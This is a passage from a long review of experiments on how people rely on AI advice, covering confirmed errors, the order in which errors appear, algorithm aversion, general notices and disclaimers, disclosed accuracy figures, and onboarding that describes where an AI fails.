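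The customer's reliance may even have been well calibrated. If a company's website is nearly always right about the company's policies, it is sensible to accept its answers, and checking each one against another page of the site would rarely be worth the effort. The customer and the lawyers both accepted false output, but only the lawyers clearly should have known better, because they had a professional duty to check and an easy way to do it.

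## Experiments on experience and seeing errors

The lawyers who filed invented citations learned from a judge that their tool had been wrong. Most people who use AI never get such a clear correction. Researchers can test whether using an AI corrects a false impression of it by controlling which errors people see, when they see them and whether anyone confirms that they were errors. People rely less on an AI after confirmed errors, and sometimes they overreact. Their reliance changes much less after errors that nobody confirms.

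### Five conversations with the same assistant

In November 2026, Cameron Jones and four colleagues reported four experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analyses for all four. Each participant first answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer. Most of the questions were about physics or probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants got about half the questions right.

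Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always argued against the participant's original answer. The main measure was the share of participants who switched to the assistant's answer in that conversation. Some participants received feedback on the correct answer after every conversation, and others received none.

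| Experiment | Feedback | Fifth question | Switched, if the assistant had always been right | Switched, if right half the time | Switched, if always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | One they were sure about and had right | 67% | – | 21% |
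| 3 (97 students) | No | One they were sure about and had right | 38% | – | 48% |

With feedback, participants followed a reliable assistant far more often than an unreliable one. Without feedback, the assistant's reliability made no clear difference. Chance could easily explain the ten-point gap in favor of the worse assistant in the last row, given groups of this size. Experiments 1 and 2 took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. Experiment 3 removed that doubt by assigning feedback at random.

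### How a good record makes an error more persuasive

The 67% in Experiment 3 is the share of people who accepted a wrong answer, though it looks like successful calibration. The assistant was always wrong in the fifth conversation, whatever its record, and participants had started with the right answer and an average confidence of 95%. The 67% applies to those who knew that their assistant had been right four times out of four, compared with 38% when nobody had confirmed the assistant's record.

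Feedback about the assistant's past answers changed how much people relied on it in general, which is reasonable when its record is perfect, but didn't show them which new answer was wrong. Prior knowledge helped more with spotting wrong answers. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the assistant's record was no guide to whether its current answer was right. Among people who had been 90% confident in their own answer, the AI succeeded about 17 percentage points more often when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a false answer. The difference was about one point among people who had been 50% confident.

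Participants also made little use of the errors they seemed to suspect. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, participants who received no feedback and disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. They resisted about half of its wrong answers, yet they followed the always-wrong assistant at least as readily in the fifth conversation. Unlike the users in the updating model, they had not simply missed its errors. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

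The choice of questions made the assistant unusually hard to judge. Each participant had confidently answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly, so an assistant that was always right and one that was always wrong both agreed with them twice. Participants therefore couldn't distinguish the two by how often the assistant agreed with them. People who test a chatbot on a subject they know well should be able to learn more, because their confident beliefs will more often be true.

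Other features of the experiments limit how far the results apply. Participants in the first three experiments were students at one US university, and nobody earned money for right answers. The five short conversations took place in a single session. The assistants had instructions to argue for false answers as persuasively as possible, and a chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake may argue for it less persuasively.

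### AI advisers and human advisers

Experiment 4 recruited 386 adults online and compared an AI adviser (GPT-5) with human ones. Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser always disagreed, the results depended on its record:

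| Adviser | Switched, if the adviser had always been right | Switched, if right half the time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

The human advisers were other participants, not experts. The researchers assigned them a side at random, so they argued against their own original answer about half the time. Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the AI's.

The AI's advantage seems to have come more from what it wrote than from any reputation AI has. The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was an AI or a human, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. Participants followed the adviser about equally often whichever they believed it was. All participants in this experiment received feedback, so the finding that people fail to adjust without feedback still rests on the student samples.

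### Errors that come early or late

If first impressions last, two people who see the same errors in a different order could end up with different beliefs. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* with 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology. Everyone reviewed the same 40 identifications of insects and other arthropods by a simulated AI, which got 19 right and 21 wrong. Some saw all the right ones first, and others all the wrong ones.

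Among people with training in entomology, those who saw the errors first had little trust in the system throughout, although it finished with 19 right answers in a row. Only eight of those 27 people said their trust had grown. Those who saw the right answers first began with high trust and lowered it as the errors appeared. The order made no clear difference for novices, who overestimated the system's accuracy either way, apparently because they could not recognise its mistakes.

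Some of the difference among the trained participants can be explained without bias. The researchers averaged eight trust ratings that people gave along the way, and someone who only tracked the share of right answers so far would have averaged about 80% in one order and 17% in the other. The participants' final estimates are better evidence of a lasting first impression, because even after seeing all 40 identifications, trained participants judged the system's overall accuracy differently depending on the order.

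A larger study, *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025), found much weaker effects. 359 participants saw 40 blurred photographs, each with a box that an AI had supposedly drawn around a face. The box was wrong in 16 of them, and participants could accept it or move it. One group saw most of the errors in the first half, another saw most of them in the second half, and a third saw them evenly spread.

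Order mattered only when the AI's box was wrong and the face was hard to find. In those cases, participants' final boxes overlapped with the AI's by 19% on average if most errors had come early, and by 24% in the other two groups. The three groups rated the AI almost identically. The results probably differed from the entomology study's partly because the order was less extreme, with some right answers in both halves. Participants could also usually see for themselves whether a box contained a face, so they had less need to rely on their impression of the AI.

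In a second experiment, 354 people had a first session with an AI that was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. The researchers then said they had updated the model. In the next session, which was the same for everyone, all three groups agreed with the AI about equally often. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear about an update. If so, announcing a new version could help people who gave up on an older one, but it could also erase caution that people still need.

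### Showing people failures before they start

Trainers can also deliberately expose people to failures. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with help from an automated fault-finder. Those who had seen it fail during training later checked its advice more, but still not always enough.

Nobody seems to have repeated that experiment with a language model. The closest recent study is *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026). In it, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by a generative AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The auction rules made it best for them to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

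| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Bid if the tool kept the same success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column is the reward multiplied by the success rate, which is what someone would bid if they expected the same success rate as in the demonstration and cared only about their average winnings. By that standard, people adjusted their bids in the right direction but too little. Their bids fell by six cents when the demonstrated success rates justified a fall of 20, and they undervalued the best tool most. They may have bid this way because they doubted the AI, but they may also have doubted their own ability, since they had to write the instructions for each diagram themselves, and some people dislike any gamble.

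Anthis and colleagues also varied which diagrams the tool failed on. They expected failures on the simplest diagrams to put people off more than failures on the most complex ones, as Dreyfuss and Raux's work on human projection implies. Average bids were 23 cents after failures on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents after failures on the most complex, a difference that chance could explain. The researchers suggest that people may not mind an AI with unhumanlike weaknesses if those weaknesses are easy to learn. The tool's weaknesses were easy to learn in this experiment because the failures always came at one end of the range of difficulty.

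### Abandoning a better forecaster

Seeing errors can also make people rely on a system too little. The best-known evidence is *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies with 2,367 people. Participants forecast either how well business students had done or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. They could choose whether a cash bonus depended on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, which in most of the studies meant their own. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's on the first task and 90% to 97% larger on the second.

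In four of the studies, the researchers varied whether participants saw the model's earlier forecasts alongside the true results. In all four, those who saw them were less likely to choose the model, even though most of the people who saw both the model's and a human's forecasts had watched the model do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered confidence in the model in all four studies, whereas seeing a human's mistakes clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one. In the first study, people would have earned an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 from their own.

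It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence in the model. The researchers had described it to the business-student forecasters as a sophisticated model by "thoughtful analysts", but it missed students' true rankings by about 23 percentile points on average. The mistake was choosing an even less accurate forecaster. Participants also had to choose one forecaster for all remaining forecasts, so they could not use the model for some cases and overrule it in others.

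Later research found that this aversion is neither universal nor fixed. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) summarises evidence that people can overcome it if they can modify an algorithm's advice. Letting them do so may increase adoption more than it improves accuracy, because their changes can make a good forecast worse. The paper also describes the opposite pattern, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. It suggests that the results conflict partly because researchers described the human and the algorithm in ways that made one seem more competent.

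In a more recent comparison, Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, a record of being right only half the time reduced how often people followed the AI by 35 percentage points, and how often they followed human advisers by six. The larger drop for the AI may not reflect the same intolerance of machine error, because people still followed the half-right AI about as often as they followed human advisers. They were also right to rely on it less, since advice that is right half the time on two-option questions is no better than guessing.

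The more important case for current AI is a system that makes some mistakes but fewer than its user, as the forecasting model did. Jones and colleagues did not test such a system, because their advisers were either always right or no better than chance before the fifth conversation. Language models may provoke less aversion than the forecasting model, because almost every numerical forecast turns out visibly wrong by some amount, while a chatbot's answer to a factual question is often exactly right.

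### A month of fact-checking with AI

Longer use could also change how well people spot errors. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed 67 people in the US and UK through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether four news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items alone. Each item was a headline with a picture, and half were fake.

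| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy after discussing an item, compared with before | 21 points higher on average |
| Unaided accuracy on new items just after using the AI, last session compared with first | 15.3 points lower |
| Unaided accuracy at the start of a session, last session compared with first | 6.8 points lower (not significant) |

The drop of 15.3 points was almost entirely on fake items. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes it as a decline "compared to before the study started", but both figures come from just after people had used the AI. Accuracy at the start of a session is the better measure of lasting skill, and the change in it could be anything from a fall of 15 points to a rise of two. Rani and colleagues therefore attribute part of the 15.3-point drop to short-term dependence or tiredness.

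The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it cannot show that the AI caused either decline. People may have become bored, or the later items may have been harder. Still, unaided accuracy did not improve on either measure, which is good reason to doubt that a month of being corrected by a chatbot teaches people to spot fakes.

However, the researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as people who began sceptical and came to feel that the AI was teaching them. These 18 did not necessarily get worse, because the published decline is an average for all participants. The classification was also loose, since the paper quotes the same words from one participant as an example of both growing scepticism and growing dependence.

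Before the study began, the researchers removed the six items, out of 55, that the AI misjudged, so participants had almost no chance to learn about its weaknesses. Following it was therefore sensible, and people who started with the wrong answer changed their minds in 81% of conversations. But if people who use a reliable AI stop practising their own judgement, they will be less able to notice when it fails, and so less likely to correct their impression of it.

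According to MIT News, Danry believes that chatbots help people learn better by asking questions than by supplying answers. In the study, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions did somewhat better on fake items afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). The researchers coded 21 conversational strategies but did not assign any at random, so the result supports running an experiment more than redesigning a chatbot.

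### When an error is informative

An error can correct a false impression only if the user recognises the error. Even then, the user may need someone to confirm it. The students who rejected wrong answers, for example, kept following the assistant.

Feedback should probably also come quickly. Jones and colleagues point out that when someone acts on advice about a job application or an investment, the result arrives late and depends on many other things. A person who doesn't get the job can't tell whether the chatbot's advice was the reason. The experiments did not test whether delayed feedback works less well, because they gave people feedback either immediately or not at all.

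The errors people see also have to be typical of the system. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) describes an experiment that deliberately gave people a false impression of an AI's accuracy. The experimenters told participants that the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which it achieved that accuracy, but it got only 66.5% of the later test questions right. Quick feedback on the practice questions would have made the exaggerated figure look correct.

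Chance can have a similar effect in a short trial. If an AI is right 90% of the time, about 35% of the people who try it on ten questions will see no errors and may conclude that it is perfect. About 26% will see two or more errors and may conclude that it is at best 80% accurate. Nourani and colleagues propose showing new users examples of both right and wrong output, so that their first impression does not depend on luck.

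Users are less likely to discover rare failures on their own. A user would have to check about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100. A trainer who wants users to know about such a failure has to show it to them deliberately, and should also tell them how rare it is. Otherwise users may give up a system that makes fewer mistakes than they do, as the forecasters did.

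## Experiments on warnings and disclosed accuracy

Developers can tell users about an AI's mistakes through a *general notice* that it may be wrong, a *specific warning* about the kind of question on which it tends to fail, or a *stated accuracy figure*. A general notice or an accuracy figure is the same for every answer, so it can improve discrimination only by making people check. A specific warning can also show them which answers need checking. Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that general notices are among the easiest remedies for organisations to use but have the weakest and most mixed effects.

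### General notices

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one version of the notice OpenAI shows ChatGPT users ("ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info.") on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases, then read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it.

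The trial rules out a dramatic effect but not a moderate one. Its margin of error runs from the notice roughly halving the odds that students changed their diagnosis to more than doubling them. The notice also had little reliance to reduce, because the students gave the AI's advice only half the weight that people gave advice in earlier experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already too low for a warning to lower it much further. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of the others. Those who saw the notice may have thought harder, but the difference could also be due to chance.

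Kıyak and colleagues wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the advice was neither right nor wrong. The trial could therefore measure how often students accepted advice, but not how well they could tell good advice from bad. If ChatGPT had usually been right, students who changed only 15% of their diagnoses would have been relying on it far too little, and a notice that reduced their reliance would have made this worse.

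Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues, in *AI talking science*, tested a different notice on 508 adults in Germany in October 2023. Participants read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot answered questions about nanoparticles in sunscreen. One group first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. This notice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its answers. Both ratings were much more strongly linked to people's general attitude towards chatbots.

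One possible reason is that participants did not take in the notice. More than half (55%) failed a later check on what they remembered about the chatbot's data sources. But excluding them did not change the result, and Greussing and colleagues suggest that the notice may have been too generic. All of the chatbot's answers were correct, so a fall in credibility would have been a step towards under-reliance. The study measured only perceptions, and participants did not have to act on the answers.

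Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and colleagues in which a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false AI-generated claims. Blanchard and colleagues add that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually also markets the system as reliable, which may cancel out the scepticism the disclaimer was meant to create.

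### A disclaimer, highlighting and implicit answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a general notice with two other remedies. They asked 400 online workers in the US to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common. One group saw plain advice, and the others saw it in one of three altered forms:

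- **Disclaimer:** the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information" because the AI might not know the user's full context.
- **Uncertainty highlighting:** words to which the model had assigned a low probability appeared in red or pink.
- **Implicit answer:** the AI gave its reasoning but left out the conclusion, so participants had to work it out.

The table compares each remedy with plain advice.

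| Remedy | Logic questions | Jars |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Less wrong advice accepted and more right advice accepted | Less weight on advice, with no better selection |
| Uncertainty highlighting | Less wrong advice accepted, and perhaps less right advice too | Fewer people fully adopted good advice |
| Implicit answer | Less wrong advice accepted, and perhaps less right advice too | Less bad advice accepted, but on one measure less good advice too |

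Only the disclaimer on the logic questions clearly improved discrimination between right and wrong advice. In the other cases, the remedies mostly reduced acceptance. Bo and colleagues' main measure is the acceptance rate for right advice divided by the rate for wrong advice, which can improve while discrimination gets worse. For example, if acceptance falls from 80% to 40% for right advice and from 60% to 25% for wrong advice, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.6, but the difference falls from 20 points to 15. The disclaimer improved both the ratio and the difference on the logic questions, because acceptance of right advice rose and acceptance of wrong advice fell.

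Even so, the disclaimer did not significantly improve people's final answers. The logic questions had five options, and participants had answered only 36% correctly on their own, so someone who rejected wrong advice often kept a wrong answer. The disclaimer's success is also one result among several comparisons and is based on only two questions. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a notice that appears under every answer, as hospital staff do with constant alarms, but participants in this study saw it only four times.

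Highlighting should in theory have worked better than a disclaimer, because it varies within and between answers. It may not have done so because the highlights were based on word probabilities. A model can assign a low probability to a word because it is unsure of a fact, or because several other words would have worked equally well. Participants read that the colours showed uncertainty, but not that they came from word probabilities. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier search experiment in which highlighting reduced over-reliance, so the result may depend on the task. In a search task, a highlighted price or measurement gives the user something definite to look up.

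### Warnings in a simulated diagnosis task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found larger effects, though not every time. Participants in their three experiments played clinicians deciding whether tissue samples showed a fictional disease. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells than light ones was positive, and for the rest it was negative. An AI labelled the first 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples with a 60 to 40 split in favour of one particular colour, and right about the other 50. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

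In the first experiment, 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the second and third, with 198 and 243 online participants, the message was a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased or make mistakes. The third experiment also had a group that read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

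| Experiment | Message | Errors on the samples the AI got wrong | Errors on the same type later, without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | None | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, no AI | 4% | 6% |

Participants who used the AI accepted 98% or 99% of its right recommendations whatever they had read, so messages that reduced acceptance of wrong recommendations improved discrimination. In the first experiment, it improved from 70 points to 85 for those who read "20% wrong". The last column shows that people repeated the AI's mistake after the AI was no longer available, though those who had read a warning did so less.

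The general warning cut errors by about 13 points in the second experiment and three points in the third. With groups of this size, chance could explain the difference, and averaging the two results suggests a reduction of about eight points. Even with the warning, participants in the third experiment made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI. Across all 60 samples, people were about 97% accurate alone but 94% accurate with the AI, which was itself right 83% of the time.

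Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing an AI's error rate protects people better than stressing its accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the evidence is weak. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group that read nothing and the "80% correct" group did not, but the two did not differ significantly from each other. Earlier studies they cite also conflict. Lacson and colleagues (2005) found that the wording affected how people used an automated aid, while Kim and Song (2020, 2023) found that both wordings lowered trust and acceptance compared with giving no figure, with no difference between them.

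The warnings probably helped because participants could see for themselves whether more cells were dark or light. By contrast, the medical students had ambiguous cases, and most of Bo and colleagues' participants could not solve the logic questions. Warnings, like hedges, seem to help most when people have another way to find the answer.

### Disclosing how accurate an adviser is

People can use an accuracy figure to decide whether to listen to an AI at all. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 545 Americans and transcripts from *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s television show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. Depending on the group, the AI was right about one, two or three of the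 five. Half the groups learned its score before deciding whether to switch.

| AI's accuracy | Switched, score hidden | Switched, score disclosed | Change in own accuracy, score hidden | Change in own accuracy, score disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40% | 24% | 17% | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60% | 25% | 23% | about +10 points | about +10 points |

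People who did not know that their adviser was right only 20% of the time were less accurate than they had been alone. Those who knew changed their answers less often and did not lose accuracy. Disclosure made no difference with the best adviser. Bhattacharya and colleagues' explanation is that people expected about 60% accuracy from any adviser, so the disclosed figure changed their behaviour only when it was lower than that.

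The fall in switching is stronger evidence than the change in accuracy. With the weakest adviser, the group that wasn't told the AI's accuracy fell from about 31% accuracy to 26%. The group that was told started at about 25%, before it knew anything about the AI, and finished at 25%. A group that starts higher has more to lose by switching to a bad adviser's answers, so some of the apparent benefit of disclosure may come from this chance difference in starting accuracy. With the 40% adviser, though, people who were told its accuracy finished significantly more accurate than people who weren't (44% compared with 38%).

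Disclosing accuracy did not reduce under-reliance on the best adviser. Anyone who copied it would have scored 60%, but participants finished at 46% to 48%. They had been right about 37% of the time alone, yet on average they were around 60% confident in their own guesses. To someone who thinks they are right 60% of the time, an AI with 60% accuracy seems no better than their own judgment. An accuracy figure for the AI can't correct this because people are mistaken about their own accuracy, but showing them their own score next to the AI's might.

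### Choosing between good and bad systems

People often choose between several AI products before they see an answer from any of them. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied this choice in a simulated market. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems, then learned whether the decision was right. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. A new set of ten appeared after every decision, so participants could not find a good system and stick with it.

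Participants given no disclosure saw only the systems' names. Those given partial disclosure also saw an accuracy label for each system. Every good system had a label of about 90%, but so did a third of the bad ones, which had done well in testing despite being built on poor data. The other bad systems had labels of about 65%. The last column below shows how often someone would choose a bad system by picking at random from those with a high label.

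| Bad systems in the market | Delegated to a bad system, no labels | Delegated to a bad system, accuracy labels | Random pick among high labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 32.1% | 5.5% | 12.5% |
| 6 of 10 | 56.6% | 34.6% | 33.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 75% |

In the first two markets, participants used the labels about as well as anyone could be expected to, or better, and gained roughly one extra right answer per ten decisions. In the worst market, the labels helped participants avoid some bad systems, but participants did not earn significantly more. The labels changed which systems people chose but not how often they delegated.

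Without labels, participants delegated too rarely when most systems were good and too often when most were bad. Their estimates of how many systems were bad hardly improved over the 30 decisions, despite ground-truth feedback after each one. Feedback helped much more in the experiments where people kept the same assistant.

Erlei and colleagues also tested full disclosure on 30 people, in the market with nine bad systems. These participants saw a data-quality rating as well as the accuracy label, so they could always identify the one good system. They still delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and about one in 13 of those went to a bad system. They made the other 42.3% themselves, on tasks where people in earlier research were right 50% to 60% of the time. They lost the equivalent of about five right answers out of 30 compared with delegating everything to the good system.

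Overconfidence could explain this, as it could in the lie-detection experiment. Erlei and colleagues also suggest that people like to stay in control. A market in which nine out of ten systems are bad may also make people wary of the good one. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because no participants had full disclosure in a market with more good systems. Participants under-relied on the good system even though they knew which one it was, so better information alone would not have been enough to prevent under-reliance.

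### When a single accuracy figure misleads

Yin and colleagues found in 2019 that people's trust in a model depended on both the accuracy the researchers stated and the accuracy people observed, and that the effect of the stated figure could change with what they observed. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, the students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate at 22%. The true rate was 17%, and the two groups that had read a figure estimated 27% and 35%. The students with the closest estimate still copied the most mistakes, so knowing roughly how often an AI fails is evidently not enough for people to recognize its errors.

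An average can also hide weak spots, as with Gans's bridge. The 83% overall accuracy of Vicente and Matute's AI was honestly measured, but the AI always got one type of sample wrong. In a clinic where half the samples were of that type, it would be right only half the time. Users who see such a precise number have little reason to doubt it.

An accuracy figure can also be correct for the test but wrong for almost everyone who uses the product. In Erlei and colleagues' worst market, only one in four systems labelled as about 90% accurate was good, and the average system with that label was right 34% of the time. Erlei and colleagues note that real suppliers have reasons to publish favourable results and omit unfavourable ones, so an accuracy figure may be just another claim about capability. Bhattacharya and colleagues' participants had a much more relevant figure than most users get, because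 it described the AI's performance on the same five transcripts they were judging.

Even an honestly reported and relevant accuracy figure mainly helps people decide how often to follow an AI. To get better at choosing which answers to follow, they need information specific to each answer.

### Warnings about a particular kind of error

None of Vicente and Matute's messages told participants which ten of the 60 samples the AI got wrong. A specific warning might have been "This AI misclassifies samples in which the dark cells have a narrow majority." Someone who followed the AI on the other 50 samples and judged those ten without its help, with the unassisted group's 4% error rate, would have classified more than 99% of the samples correctly, compared with 83% for the AI and 97% for people working alone.

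There is less evidence on specific warnings than on general ones. Blanchard and colleagues single out a 2023 study by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people descriptions of where an AI tended to fail. The descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately across three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues consider this approach promising, but they found no study that varied the subject of the answers to see whether people check more carefully on subjects they know to be risky.

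Specific warnings also require more of developers and users. Developers have to know where the system fails and update the warning when they change the model. Users have to recognise the risky cases, which is easy when they can do so by counting coloured cells but harder when the warning is about "complex legal questions". They may also assume that a warning about one weakness means everything else is safe. An experiment could test this by warning people about one kind of error, planting a second kind that the warning does not mention, and comparing how many of each they catch.

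## Experiments on onboarding and demonstrations

Onboarding can teach people what an AI is for, how it works, where it fails or how to check its answers. Lessons on where it fails can show people which answers need checking, but lessons on its purpose or inner workings, like general notices, do not. Experiments provide some evidence that teaching people where an AI fails helps, though the gains are modest. In one recent study, people who had learned how a writing assistant works left more of its errors uncorrected.

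### Describing where an AI fails

In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, classify satellite images or identify birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's answers, and a third also saw descriptions of the AI's weak spots. Each person judged 20 ordinary items and ten from two weak spots, such as reviews with more than three exclamation marks or photographs of two similar woodpeckers. The simulated AI was right on 19 of the ordinary items but only three of the other ten. The third group read a sentence such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance" beside each of those ten.

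With the descriptions, people were significantly more accurate than people working alone on the reviews and the birds, but not on the satellite images, where people working alone already got about 90% right. Their overall accuracy was not significantly higher in any task than that of people who saw only the AI's answers. They corrected significantly more of the AI's errors in only one of the six weak spots, the woodpeckers. On those images, people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people working alone, and the descriptions prevented this. These results are weaker than Blanchard and colleagues suggest when they credit the descriptions with better error checking in all three tasks. However, each group had only about 23 people after exclusions, so the experiment could have missed moderate benefits.

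The fake-review task shows that people can fail to use even very informative descriptions. On a question with two options, if an AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite of its answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's verdict in both weak spots and accepted it everywhere else would have got 26 of the 30 reviews right. Accepting every verdict would have given 22, and participants averaged fewer than that even with the descriptions. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that people did not know what to do when they learned that the AI was probably wrong. Telling them to choose the opposite answer might have worked better than giving them a percentage.

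Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that people relied more on the AI for ordinary items once they knew where it was weak. This would help remedy under-reliance, but they report no significant difference on those items between people who saw the descriptions and people who saw only the AI's answers.

### Learning rules for when to rely on an AI

Someone has to find an AI's weak spots before anyone can teach them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed a way to do this automatically:

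1. People do the task with and without the AI, which produces a record of when they rely on it and who is right.
2. An algorithm groups similar items and looks for groups in which people's habits cost them accuracy, for example because they ignore the AI where it usually does better than they do.
3. A language model describes each group in words, and the software looks for counterexamples to improve the description. In one case, "highway at night" became an uncongested highway at night after the software found a busy city street that resembled the original description.
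4. New users try an item from each group and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then read the rule, browse more examples and repeat any lessons they got wrong.

The written descriptions address a problem in the researchers' earlier work, where participants had to describe the AI's weak spots themselves. Only half did so accurately, and those people performed better than the rest.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, which had about 50 people in each group, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the second, people answered multiple-choice exam questions with advice from GPT-3.5. Some people also saw live recommendations, which displayed the relevant rule beside the AI's answer.

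| Help given | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (person alone) | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI's advice | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| AI's advice and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| AI's advice, lessons and live recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| AI's advice and live recommendations | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| AI's advice and practice with feedback, but no rules | 80.4% | – |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points. People who took them did better than the AI, which was right 79% of the time. On a question with two options, people can beat the AI only by rejecting more of its wrong answers than its right ones. These people could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, although Mozannar and colleagues do not report how often they accepted right and wrong answers. They also chose to use the AI's answer more often (25.5%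 of the time, versus 16.5% without lessons), so the improvement did not come from becoming more suspicious of the AI in general.

It is less clear whether the rules caused the improvement. People who practised with feedback but saw no rules did not do significantly better than people who had no training, and Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the rules mattered. But results from training with and without the rules differed by only 2.2 points, which chance could easily explain.

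The lessons did not help with the exam questions. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than people working alone, so there were probably few subjects in which people would have done better by ignoring it. Its explanations also sometimes included expressions of doubt, so people may already have known when to be careful. Current models answer exam questions far better than GPT-3.5 did, so people have even less to gain from rules of this kind. Rules are more promising where people and AI have different strengths.

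Everyone in these experiments, including people who had no lessons, first read a card that gave the AI's average accuracy and its accuracy on several kinds of item. The experiments therefore tested what lessons add to such a card. Part of the traffic-light card was hard to use because it gave the AI's accuracy as 90% for images with more than five traffic lights and 62% for images with one to four, but people did not yet know whether an image contained any.

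### More satisfied users or better-calibrated ones

Cabrera and colleagues' descriptions improved accuracy in one weak spot without significantly changing how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. An older study found the opposite pattern. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested three ways to prepare people for an email assistant that highlighted requests for meetings and was right only half the time:

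- **Accuracy indicator:** a gauge showed that the assistant was 50% accurate.
- **Examples:** a table showed how the assistant had judged four sentences, including one it apparently got wrong.
- **User control:** a slider let people ask for more detections or fewer.

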